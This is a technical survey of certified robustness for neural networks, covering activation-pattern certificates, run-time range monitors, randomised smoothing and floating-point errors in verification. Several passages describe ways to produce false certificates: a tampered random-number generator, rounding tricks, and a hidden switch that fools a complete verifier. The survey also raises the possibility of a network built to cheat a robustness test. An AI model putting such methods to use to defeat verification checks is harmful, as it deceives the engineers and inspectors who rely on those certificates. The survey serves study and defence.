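A pattern marks each hidden unit as on, off or unspecified. An input follows the pattern if it turns on every unit marked "on" and leaves off every unit marked "off". Unspecified units may be on or off. Changing a unit's mark to unspecified makes the pattern more general. This removes a condition, so the region of inputs that follow the pattern grows or stays the same. The most general pattern leaves every unit unspecified and covers the whole input space. The most specific patterns mark every unit as on or off, and the network is linear within each of their regions.

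If Fᵢ(x) is the score of class i, a certificate for class c proves that

for all x that follow the pattern, and all classes k ≠ c: F꜀(x) − Fₖ(x) > 0

Existing verifiers can attempt this proof. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the verification problem for any condition on the inputs, and notes that an exact solution is possible when the condition and the network are piecewise linear. Activation patterns in a ReLU network meet this requirement. The verifier adds the condition z ≥ 0 for each unit marked "on" and z ≤ 0 for each unit marked "off". This makes those units stable, so specifying more units usually makes the proof easier.

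In the three-unit network, the pattern with h1 on, h3 off and h2 unspecified covers the inputs from −5 to 0.6. The score there is x + 5, so all of these inputs are in class A. No certified ball around x = 0 could reach x = −4, because the class changes at about 0.895 on the other side. Specifying that h2 is on would only shrink the region to inputs from −1 to 0.6. The conditions on h1 and h3 are both necessary, because the pattern would include x = −6 without the first and x = 1 without the second, and both inputs are in class B.

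Some inputs can be certified with a ball but not with a pattern. The inputs 0.7 and 1 both switch on all three units but belong to different classes, so no pattern can certify x = 0.7. Geng and colleagues therefore combine a pattern with a ball and certify only the inputs that meet both conditions.

A pattern certificate also doesn't guarantee any minimum distance between an input and the nearest change of class. Every input below −5 leaves h1 off and is in class B, so "h1 off" is a valid pattern for class B. Its region touches the class A region at −5, so a tiny change to an input near −5 can move it from one certified region into the other.

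### Mining patterns from examples

In the 2022 work, Geng and colleagues built a pattern for each MNIST digit. They ran the training images of that digit through a network with four layers of 256 units and counted how often each unit was on. With a threshold δ of 0.99, they marked a unit "on" if it was on for at least 99% of the images and "off" if it was on for at most 1%. They left the others unspecified. A lower threshold specifies more units, so fewer images follow the pattern. Their counts for the ten digits add up as follows:

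| Threshold δ | Test images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases where a test image follows another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 7.8% | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved that the network classifies every input in the input space that follows the pattern for 1 as a 1. That pattern covers 84% of the test images of a 1. The patterns at δ = 1 cover more images but are too general, and Geng and colleagues could construct inputs that follow the patterns of any two digits at once. They proved that no input follows the patterns of two digits at δ = 0.99.

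Their other proofs combine an activation pattern with a ball around an image. They took seven MNIST images known to have adversarial examples nearby. Using the patterns for δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the inputs following the pattern all get the same class within 0.05 of all seven images, and within 0.3 of six. The certificates don't cover the adversarial examples that are still in those balls, because those examples don't follow the pattern. A system therefore benefits only if it checks the pattern of each input it receives.

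The CIFAR-10 results are weaker. At a radius of 0.12 and δ = 0.90, Marabou found proofs for three of seven images, and each proof rules out only one of the nine wrong classes. On MNIST, fewer than 8% of test images follow their pattern at that threshold, and the paper gives no such figure for CIFAR-10.

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, had already looked for patterns within a single layer. They trained a decision tree to predict the network's output class from which units in the layer are on. Each path through the tree is a candidate pattern. They discarded any path if the data included inputs that followed it but that the network assigned to a different class, and they passed some of the remaining paths to the verifier Reluplex.

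One of the networks that Gopinath and colleagues studied was an ACAS Xu network with six layers of 50 units. Out of 384,221 inputs, about 109,000 matched a single pattern in the fifth layer, and the network's advice for all of them was "clear of conflict". The units that the tree had picked were enough to predict this advice on every example, but the proof succeeded only after the researchers had added conditions until the pattern specified 48 of the layer's 50 units.

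Other advice was harder to summarise. For "weak left", the tree produced 776 patterns in that layer, which together covered 3,742 inputs, or fewer than five each on average.

Patterns can also be an intermediate step in a proof about ordinary inputs. To show that every input in a set A leads to an output B, a verifier can show that every input in A produces a particular pattern and that this pattern always leads to B. One ACAS Xu property took seven minutes to prove this way, compared with 31 minutes directly. An engineer defines A by distances, angles and speeds, so nobody needs to know what the pattern means.

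### Minimal patterns

Mined patterns specify many units that, like h2, the proof does not need. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, looked for minimal patterns. A pattern is minimal if a verifier can prove it but none of its more general versions. They tried three methods, each starting from the mined pattern.

The conservative method goes through the specified units one at a time. It changes a unit to unspecified and calls the verifier. If the proof still succeeds, the unit stays unspecified; otherwise, the method restores its state. This takes about one verifier call per unit.

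The statistical method drops several units at once. In each round it keeps every remaining unit with probability θ and calls the verifier on the result. If the proof succeeds, the next round starts from the smaller pattern, and if it fails, the method draws again. If the proof needs s particular units, setting θ = e^(−1/s) gives a probability of 1/e, about 37%, that they all survive a round. Geng and colleagues prove that the expected number of calls then grows at most in proportion to s log N, where N is the number of units. This reduces the number of calls only if s is small. For the digit 0, where the conservative method kept 480 of 751 units, the bound would be thousands of calls.

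The optimistic method runs standard attacks on training images to collect adversarial examples before it calls the verifier. To exclude an adversarial example, a pattern has to specify at least one unit whose state differs in that example. The method therefore keeps every unit that differs in at least one adversarial example and drops the rest. A verifier still has to check the resulting pattern, because the attacks may have missed some errors.

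These are the results for the digit 0, on the same MNIST network as before:

| Method | Units specified | Verifier calls | Test images of a 0 that follow the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined pattern, δ = 0.99 | 751 | 1 | 71.51% |
| Conservative | 480 | 751 | 98.78% |
| Statistical | 532 | 33 | 93.01% |
| Optimistic | 618 | 15 | 81.32% |

Geng and colleagues estimate that the conservative pattern's region has 10⁸ times the volume of the mined pattern's region. In 784 dimensions, making a box only 2.4% wider in each direction increases its volume by the same factor.

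The last column may overstate what the proofs cover. Geng and colleagues count a pattern as verified whether the proof uses the pattern alone or adds a ball, and they do not state which they did for MNIST. If they added balls, the proofs cover less than the column suggests. The two papers also give different figures for the mined patterns. The later one reports that 70% of test 1s follow the pattern mined for that digit, compared with 84% in the earlier one, although the network and threshold are the same.

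On a small network that classifies breast tumours from a table of measurements, the conservative method cut the patterns for the two classes from 102 and 93 units to 31 and 32. The share of test cases that follow these patterns rose from about 80% to 95.35% and 94.37%. The network's accuracy is 95.61%, so the patterns cover nearly every case it classifies correctly.

For ACAS Xu, Geng and colleagues measured how much of the "weak left" region each kind of certificate covers in one situation, a head-on encounter:

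| Certificate | Share of the region covered |
|---|---|
| Balls around three reference points | 4.23% |
| A separate pattern for each of the three points | 7.64% |
| One pattern mined from the three points | 10.61% |
| One pattern mined from the whole region | 26.36% |
| The same pattern after removing unneeded units | 32.43% |

The fairest comparison is between 4.23% and 10.61%, since both use the same three points. Removing units adds about six percentage points. Most of the later gain comes from using far more data, and two-thirds of the region remains uncovered.

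Geng and colleagues call a unit essential if it appears in at least one minimal pattern, and they suggest that essential units are responsible for the network's robust predictions. The evidence for this is weak. A network can have several minimal patterns, and a unit in one may be missing from another. Which one the conservative method finds depends on the order in which it tries the units. The method also keeps a unit whenever the verifier exceeds its five-minute limit. For one class of tumour, the optimistic method picked 43 units, which included only 25 of the 31 in the conservative pattern.

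The verified results still hold, because the verifier, unlike DLV, lets every unspecified unit vary. A poor choice of units only makes the certified region smaller than it could be.

VGG-19, a large ImageNet network, lacks that protection because verifiers cannot handle it. Geng and colleagues only estimated its patterns, for five classes and the 8,192 units of the fully connected layers. Heat maps of the image areas that influence the classification looked almost the same when computed from only the units in the pattern. They also made 100 adversarial examples for each image they tested, and none still followed the pattern of its original class. But these attacks were designed only to change the network's answer. An attack designed to preserve the pattern as well would be a harder test, and only a proof could rule out its success.

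The VGG-19 figures also contain an anomaly. For two of the five classes, the optimistic method's pattern covers fewer test images than the mined pattern, which is impossible if the method only drops units.

### Hidden values that stay within the training range

A proof can also rest on an assumption about hidden values that the system checks every time it runs. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, applied this idea to an Audi network that reads a camera image and suggests where the car should go next. They wanted to prove, for example, that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. But nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a formula over pixels, and the network was too large to verify as a whole.

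For the first problem, they trained a small second network to recognise a right-hand bend from the hidden values in a late layer. For the second problem, they verified only the layers after that layer. The verifier searches for hidden values that the second network recognises as a right-hand bend but that lead to steering far left. If it finds none, no image that the second network recognises as a right-hand bend can lead to steering far left.

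Cheng and colleagues recorded the lowest and highest value of each hidden unit over the training images, and sometimes the range of the difference between neighbouring units. The proof assumes that hidden values stay within these ranges, because allowing all possible values would be too cautious and include some that no real road produces. A monitor checks each new image and raises a warning if a value falls outside its range.

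The three-unit network shows why the monitor matters. Suppose the training inputs run from −0.5 to 0.5. The recorded ranges then keep h3 at 0, and class A is guaranteed within them. At x = 1, h3 is 4 and the monitor gives a warning. The false certificate in the illustration of DLV came from assuming, without checking, that h3 stays at 0.

With this method, Cheng and colleagues proved that the Audi network never outputs "far left" on a right-hand bend, provided the assumptions hold. They could not prove that it never outputs "straight on" there, and suspected that the network itself was the cause.

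The monitor does not cover their other assumption, that the second network recognises bends perfectly. If γ is the probability that an image shows a bend and the second network misses it, they claim the guarantee only with probability 1 − γ. For some conditions γ would be large. When they tried to recognise vehicles in adjacent lanes from the late layer, accuracy was close to chance, probably because the earlier layers had discarded that information.

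### Predicted class and true class

A pattern describes how the network processes an input, so inputs with the same pattern can have different true labels. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues took an image of a 1 that the network classified as a 2 and extracted its pattern. From the pattern's region they could draw many more images that the network misclassified in the same way. They present this as a tool for finding the cause of errors, and it is a good one, but it also shows that a valid pattern for "2" can cover images of a 1.

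The same question arises for the 24 test images in the table that follow another digit's pattern at δ = 0.99. Geng and colleagues argue that these images are better described as mislabelled than as misclassified, and the examples they print do look ambiguous. They may be right about many of the images, but they did not ask independent judges. Their argument also covers only ordinary test images. It does not address the classifier that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, where a faint stroke can turn a 1 into a 4 for a human reader without changing the pattern.

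High coverage is therefore not enough to make a pattern useful. The condition "class c has the highest score" covers every input that the network assigns to c, including its mistakes, and it needs no proof. Gopinath and colleagues warned in 2019 that patterns in a layer too close to the output are uninteresting. A pattern adds information if the network is right more often on inputs that follow it. The 2022 patterns seem to pass this test, since the number of images with the wrong label falls much faster than coverage as the patterns become more specific. Minimal patterns are more general, and the 2024 paper does not report how many images of other digits follow them.

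A recent example comes close to the trivial case. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turns the 2019 method into a tool that can also use numerical thresholds on hidden values. On MNIST, the tool proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. The rule applies to a layer of ten units, apparently the ten class scores. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and every other score except the one for 9 to be below that, which almost requires 5 to have the highest score. The proof also covers only a box around the training images that follow the rule. When a proof fails, the tool narrows the region, if necessary to a single training image.

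### New inputs

An input that follows no verified pattern gets no certificate, so poor coverage makes patterns less useful but not unsound. On MNIST, coverage carries over well to new images from the same source. The conservative pattern for 0 covers 98.68% of the training images and 98.78% of the test images.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that most attempts to specify correctness depend on the distribution of inputs the network will receive in operation. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) compares three tools that predict at run time whether a network's answer is right, one of them based on Gopinath and colleagues' patterns. The paper cautions that such monitors work mainly for inputs distributed like the training data.

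Unproved patterns can fail even on new data from the same source. In the 2025 work, Gopinath and colleagues found a rule for the digit 2 that held for all 917 training images that matched its pattern, but for only 94.66% of the matching test images. Marabou proved that the network never classifies a matching input within the training ranges as 4 to 9, but it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3.

The largest experiment used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on photographs of cars and trucks. The tool used 263,168 hidden values per image to learn one rule for when CLIP is right and another for when it is wrong. Neither rule had an exception in the training images, but on new images the first was correct 67% of the time and the second 36%.

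The reported results suggest that these rules do not show the potential Gopinath and colleagues see in them. The percentages imply that CLIP was right on 100 of the new images and wrong on 49, so a rule that called every answer right would also have been correct 67% of the time. With hundreds of thousands of hidden values and only about 350 training images, a rule can easily fit by chance.

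## Certificates obtained by random sampling

Randomised smoothing classifies an input by majority vote over noisy copies of it. It can certify networks as large as VGG-19 or CLIP, which verifiers cannot handle, because it never examines the hidden units. The more one-sided the vote, the larger the radius around the input within which the winning class cannot change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the now-standard formula for this radius in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* and applied it to full-size ImageNet photographs, which no other certified method could handle at the time.

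### The radius

The method starts from a base classifier f, which can be any classifier, and a noise level σ. To make a noisy copy of an input x, a program adds an independent random number to each of its values, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g gives x the class that f is most likely to return for such a copy:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + noise) = c)

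Suppose that f returns class A with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Then g returns A for every input within an L2 distance R of x, where

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so a noise level of 0.5 gives a radius of 1.16.

The proof assumes the worst base classifier consistent with p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, a rival class B gets 1% of the noisy copies of x. When an attacker moves the input, the noisy copies move with it, and more of them may land in B's region. B gains most if its region lies where the move multiplies the density of copies by the largest factor, which is far out in the direction of the move. The worst case is therefore a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, with 1% of the copies beyond it. That boundary is 2.33 standard deviations, or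 1.16, from x, and B gets half of the copies only when the input reaches it.

This argument needs no assumption about f, and it gives the largest radius that is valid for every classifier with the same p. Cullen and colleagues note that it has performed better than earlier derivations, which used tools from differential privacy.

The three-unit network assigns class A to inputs from −5 to about 0.895. With σ = 0.5, it assigns 96.3% of the noisy copies of x = 0 to class A, which gives a certified radius of 0.895. This equals the full distance from x = 0 to the class boundary because only one boundary is within reach of the noise, as in the worst case that the formula assumes.

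### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter estimate it by sampling:

1. The program runs f on 100 noisy copies of the input and picks the most common class.
2. It runs f on 100,000 new copies and counts how often that class appears.
3. From the count, it computes a lower bound on p that has a probability of at most α of being too high. They set α to 0.001. If the bound is above one half, the program returns the class and the radius, and otherwise it abstains.

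If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the chosen class, the lower bound is about 0.989. Using this bound instead of 0.99 reduces the radius at σ = 0.5 from 1.16 to 1.14. If all the copies agree, the bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed 3.8σ, even if f gives the same class to every input. More copies raise this limit very slowly. It is 1.5σ with 100 copies and 3.2σ with 10,000, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million.

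Certifying a large radius therefore requires a lot of noise, which makes the images harder to classify. These are the 2019 results on 500 ImageNet test images:

| L2 radius | Best noise level σ | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute on a graphics processor. Like any certificate over a ball, it does not show that the true label stays the same within the radius.

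### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not the base network f. Suppose we alter the three-unit network so that it assigns inputs between 0.30 and 0.31 to class B. At x = 0 with σ = 0.5, this lowers p to about 0.957 and the radius to 0.86. The smoothed classifier still returns A at 0.305, as certified, but f returns B. An engineer who certifies g and then deploys f therefore has no guarantee.

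The vote can also differ from f at the centre of the ball. With σ = 5, fewer than half of the noisy copies of any input land between −5 and 0.895, so the smoothed three-unit network never returns A. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann describe the general effect in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021). As the noise level rises, enclosed regions shrink and open ones expand, so some classes lose more accuracy than others.

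A deployed system also has to estimate the vote. In Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's ImageNet experiments, a prediction from 100 noisy copies of an image took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can move an image to a point just inside the certified radius where the vote is nearly tied. The smoothed classifier still assigns the same class there, but the program will often abstain.

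A certificate can also be wrong by chance. At α = 0.001, we should expect up to 10 false certificates among 10,000 inputs, or up to 108 an hour if we certify every image from a camera that takes 30 a second. Most of these errors are probably harmless, since a slight overestimate of p makes the radius only slightly too large, and the class changes inside it only if f is close to the worst case. Lowering α makes errors rarer and shrinks the radius only slightly. With 100,000 samples, lowering α from 0.001 to one in a million reduces the largest possible radius from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

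### Noise levels chosen for each input

A single noise level σ does not suit all inputs equally well. An input far from any class boundary could tolerate more noise and so get a larger radius, while one near a boundary may need less noise to be classified correctly. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, therefore adjusted σ for each input to maximize its radius. With the same base networks, this raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 40.1% to 47.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.0% to 53.6% on ImageNet. When the adjusted noise was also used in training, these figures rose to 50.4% and 58.4%.

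The standard proof does not cover this method, as Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge. The proof compares the votes at x and at a nearby input under the same noise, but the system would choose a new noise level for the nearby input. For example, the three-unit network has a certified radius of 0.895 at x = 0 with σ = 0.5. If the system used σ = 5 at x = 0.1, which is well inside the certified ball, it would return B.

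Súkeník and colleagues prove that small differences in σ between nearby inputs can void a certificate when the inputs have many values. The noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and its length is about 55σ, with a typical variation of 1.3%. A base classifier could therefore return A for noise of the usual length and B for slightly shorter noise. Lowering σ a little would then change the vote even if the input stayed the same. For p = 0.999, no certificate is possible if σ at the nearby input is lower by more than 9.2% on MNIST, 4.7% on CIFAR-10 or 0.6% on ImageNet. Certifying a useful radius requires an even smaller difference.

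Alfarra and colleagues address this problem by having the system store every input it classifies, together with the class and the certified ball. If a new input falls inside an old ball, the system returns the old class. If the new ball overlaps an old one of a different class, the system shrinks the new ball. This makes the certificates consistent, but the memory grows with every input, and the system's answer can depend on the order in which inputs arrive. An attacker who submits an altered image first could cause the system to misclassify the original.

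Alfarra and colleagues never found two overlapping balls with different classes in their experiments, so the memory did not change their results. This is reassuring for ordinary test images, but those tend to lie far apart, and the memory matters most when somebody submits an altered copy of an earlier input.

Súkeník and colleagues instead let σ change very slowly between inputs, by about 1% per unit of distance in one setting, and reduce the certified radius to account for the change. Their method needs no memory, but the gains were small. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, it improved on constant noise at low noise levels and was generally worse at higher ones. On ImageNet, the calculation was numerically unstable. They conclude that choosing noise per input has limited potential.

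*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) avoids the problem by combining several smoothed classifiers, each with its own fixed noise level, and using abstention to decide which one answers. The paper reports much larger certified radii than Súkeník and colleagues' method. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) still warns that methods with input-dependent noise may be unsound.

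### Faulty or tampered noise

The lower bound on p also assumes that the samples are independent. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) describes a classifier that violates this assumption by returning 0 the first million times it runs and 1 from then on. A program could certify class 0 at one input and class 1 at its neighbour, depending only on when it tested them.

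The noise must also follow a normal distribution with the stated σ. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) studied an attacker who can alter the random-number generator. They modified PCG64, the default generator in the Python library NumPy. PCG64 produces 64-bit integers, which NumPy converts into normally distributed numbers. One bit sets the number's sign and eight others help determine its size, so changing a few bits distorts the noise.

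The experiment covered 500 CIFAR-10 images, each certified with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 samples. The table includes images that received the same class with the altered and unaltered random number generators. The frequency test, one of 15 in a suite from the US standards agency NIST, checks whether ones and zeros are equally common in a generator's output. A good generator should pass at least 980 of 1,000 runs.

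| Change to the noise | Radius inflated at least 1.5 times | Largest inflation | Frequency tests passed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All numbers made positive | 28% of images | 81 times | 0 |
| Some negative numbers made positive | 9% of images | 18 times | 299 |
| Some numbers moved towards zero | 7% of images | 6 times | 309 |

Moving numbers towards zero inflates the radius because the noisy copies stay closer to the original image and so agree more often, while the formula still multiplies by the full σ. The largest inflation factors may overstate the danger, since a tiny correct radius makes the ratio large. But even a factor of two matters. When Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they found adversarial examples for 17% of images at 1.5 times the certified radius and for 53% at twice that radius.

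Dahiya and colleagues describe the attacks as very hard to detect, which is true only when the tests use little data. The figures in the table come from sequences of a million bits, and at that length three of the NIST tests detected every altered generator. Pass rates fell clearly only above 100,000 bits, while NIST's recommended minimum for these three tests is 100 bits. A separate normality test on 5,000 finished numbers did not detect the mildest change in the last row.

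Dahiya and colleagues recommend checking the finished noise with several tests and about 100,000 samples, because no single test reliably caught every change. These checks are too slow to run continuously, as the NIST suite alone takes hours. Using a cryptographic generator instead can take several thousand instructions per number, and certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 noisy copies uses about 15 billion random numbers. The attack requires control of the generator, but Dahiya and colleagues point out that the US National Security Agency once placed a backdoor in a generator that a widely used cryptography library adopted.

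### Rounding in the noise

Rounding is a problem for smoothing when the program adds noise to the input. Rounding inside the network is harmless, because the theorem holds for any f, including the function the program actually computes.

Voráček and Hein show that rounding errors can make a certificate false, using a classifier for a single number x. It returns class 1 if (x − a) + a = x and class 0 otherwise, where a = 210/255. In exact arithmetic the equation always holds. On a computer it holds for essentially every noisy copy of a, because adding the noise to a has already rounded the result in a compatible way, but for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the program certifies class 1 within 1.26 of a, or within 1.9 using the standard statistical bound. The smoothed classifier returns class 0 at x = 0, which is 0.82 from a and therefore inside both certified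 ranges.

The same trick works on images. Voráček and Hein applied the check to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, with σ = 1. Nearly every noisy copy of the original passed, which gives a certified radius of 3.81. When they raised 512 randomly chosen values by 1/255, an L2 change of less than 0.09, at most 20% of the noisy copies passed. A standard network of linear layers and ReLU units can perform this check for a whole set of images. Voráček and Hein proved that a classifier can have 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, sorted into two classes, while every image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

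This happens because the theorem relies on the noisy copies of neighbouring inputs overlapping, so that a vote at one input gives information about the other. With rounded numbers, some noisy values are possible for one input but not for the other. Voráček and Hein found that an image can have a neighbour, two steps away in each value, for which the chance of overlap is at most 99% per value. If this holds for half of the 3,072 values, the chance that a noisy copy of the first image could also have come from the second is at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about two in ten million.

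The repair rounds each noisy value to a multiple of 1/255 before the network receives it. The program draws these rounded values directly, using thresholds computed to high precision, instead of rounding the output of an ordinary noise generator. The method needs only fair random bits, but tampering with their source would still defeat it. In the single-number example, the certified radius falls to 0.6, correctly below 0.82.

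The repair takes almost no extra time if the program draws one set of noise and reuses it for every image:

| Test set | Standard method | Repaired, noise reused | Repaired, new noise each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (100,000 samples) | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet (10,000 samples) | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

Reusing noise doesn't change each certificate's failure probability, but the failures are no longer independent, so one unrepresentative set of noise samples could invalidate many certificates at once. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the repair changed certified accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. Voráček and Hein found no ordinary network with a false certificate of this kind. They worry mainly that a company could deliberately build such a network to pass a robustness test, much as car makers programmed diesel engines to recognise emissions tests.

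Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked smoothed versions of an ordinary network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. For each image, they tried 1,000 slightly different changes within the certified radius and counted a success if any of them changed the result of the vote. At σ = 7, the attack succeeded on 21.11% of images when each vote used 100 noisy copies of the image, and on 4.79% when it used 10,000. At σ = 1, the rates were 0.24% and 0.05%.

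Sampling error could explain much of this. If the correct class has a true share of 60%, it loses a vote of 100 copies about 1.7% of the time. An attacker who makes 1,000 tries, each with fresh noise, can expect about 17 such losses and needs only one. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rates relate to the method's own failure probability. Their experiment is therefore good evidence against using small samples, but it reveals little about the effect of rounding. They propose computing radii with intervals that always contain the exact result, but tested this only on linear classifiers.

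### Smoothing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have extended smoothing beyond small pixel changes. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists versions for rotations, tampered training data and groups of cooperating agents. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies maps that show which pixels influenced a network's decision.

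Sampling still takes a lot of computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation. The method approximates the network near the input by a linear function and calculates how noise passes through that function. It certifies almost ten times as fast as standard smoothing and reports higher certified accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, with the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes to all input values), it reports 81.0% certified accuracy at radius 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. Standard smoothing needs no assumption about the network, but a result for a linear approximation applies to the real network only with a valid bound on the difference between the two.

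Even a few hundred runs per input can take a lot of compute with a large language model. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a language model that looks for attacks in network traffic, using 200 samples per certificate. At σ = 0.25 and a failure probability of 0.001, 200 samples can certify a radius of at most 0.46, even if the model makes the same prediction on every sample.

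The paper also tests the detector with attacks designed against a different, simpler model. The detector's accuracy under these attacks exceeded its certified accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, which the paper attributes to a conservative statistical bound. The attacks may also have been weak, since they were not designed for the language model.

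## Real-number proofs and floating-point networks

Most certificates apply to a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the network in use runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of nearly every addition and multiplication. Each rounding error is usually smaller than one part in ten million, but such errors can still change the predicted class if the two highest scores are almost equal or if someone built the network to amplify them.

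### Rounding depends on the order of operations

Most networks use single-precision floating point, also called float32, which stores each number with 24 significant binary digits. That is enough for every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but just above 2²⁴ only even numbers fit. A computer therefore rounds 2²⁴ + 1 back to 2²⁴, and

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0

The exact answer is 1, and the computer gets it right if it subtracts first:

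(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

A hidden unit that reads a whole CIFAR-10 image adds up 3,072 products, and the order depends on the software library and the processor.

Rounding can also make a function behave in a way its formula rules out. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never falls as x rises. In float32, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029, because the computer rounds 1 + |x| up at the second input.

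Rounding can make a certificate false in two ways. The running network may round, so that it computes a slightly different function from the one the verifier analysed. The verifier may also round in its own calculations and reach a wrong result even about the exact network. (Rounding inside the network does not affect randomised smoothing.)

### False certificates from a complete verifier

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, produced false certificates for ordinary trained networks. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the robustness question into an optimisation problem and passes it to a commercial solver. Their method has three steps:

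1. They dim a test image until MIPVerify can only just certify it.
2. They use the verifier to find the image in the ball with the smallest margin, which is now almost zero.
3. They add random changes of at most two ten-millionths per pixel to that image, staying inside the ball, until the running network changes its answer.

They tried this on 32 MNIST images at an L∞ radius of 0.1 and 32 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, with five ways of computing the same convolutional layers:

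| Implementation | False certificates, MNIST | False certificates, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| Processor, default method | 3 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 of 32 | 7 of 32 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 of 32 | 25 of 32 |

The Winograd method is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, which probably explains why it failed most often. In 18 of the 82 successful cases, the third step was unnecessary because the running network already misclassified the image from the second step. Most of the other 238 cases do not show that the certificate was true. Jia and Rinard attribute these unsuccessful cases to verifier timeouts and to differences between the verifier's arithmetic and the network's, which left some images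 too far from the class boundary.

These certificates were false only for inputs that MIPVerify could barely certify. CROWN, an incomplete verifier that bounds the network with straight lines, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds were too loose for such borderline cases. But when Jia and Rinard could also choose the weights, they built a network for which CROWN issued a false certificate under all five implementations.

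### A rounding error inside the solver

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) attack the verifier MIPVerify with a network in which two huge numbers cancel and leave a small one. The running network adds the small number last, so it gets the sum right. MIPVerify's solver adds the numbers in a different order and loses the small one, just as the computer lost the 1 in the example above. The verifier then treats a working part of the network as if it were always off.

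Zombori and colleagues used this part as a hidden switch in an MNIST classifier. A small change to one pixel turns the switch on, and the network then outputs the digit after the one it would otherwise have given. This change fits inside the L∞ ball of radius 0.1 around every image, so every test image has an adversarial example. MIPVerify reported adversarial examples for 4.38% of test images, the same as for the network without the switch.

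Their defence is to change every weight at random by about one part in a billion before verification, so that the two huge numbers no longer cancel exactly. In about half of the cases this permanently disables the switch, and in the other half the switch still works but the verifier can detect it. In one such network, MIPVerify found the problem for 98.3% of the test images. Test accuracy after the change was 98.11%. An inspector who approves the altered network and requires the supplier to deploy that version is protected in both cases. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks would get past this defence.

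### One network, many running programs

A verifier is theoretically sound if its certificates are true of the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they are true of the program that runs. The three-unit network shows how much these can differ. Suppose an engineer rewrites it so that h1 adds 2²⁶ to x + 5 and the score subtracts 2²⁶ again. For inputs above −5, this doesn't change the score in exact arithmetic. At x = −0.95 the exact score is 4.05, and it stays positive within a radius of 0.1, so a verifier can certify class A.

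Float32 numbers just above 2²⁶ are 8 apart. At x = −0.95, the program rounds 4.05 up to 8 and returns class A. At x = −1.04, it rounds 3.96 down to 0 and returns class B. The certificate therefore holds for the exact network but not for the program. A better real-number verifier would not catch the error, because it does not occur in exact arithmetic.

A different program for the same network might also have no error. Since h1 is always on here, an optimising program could merge it into the output layer and cancel the two constants before x enters the calculation. The network would then pass every test on one machine and fail on another.

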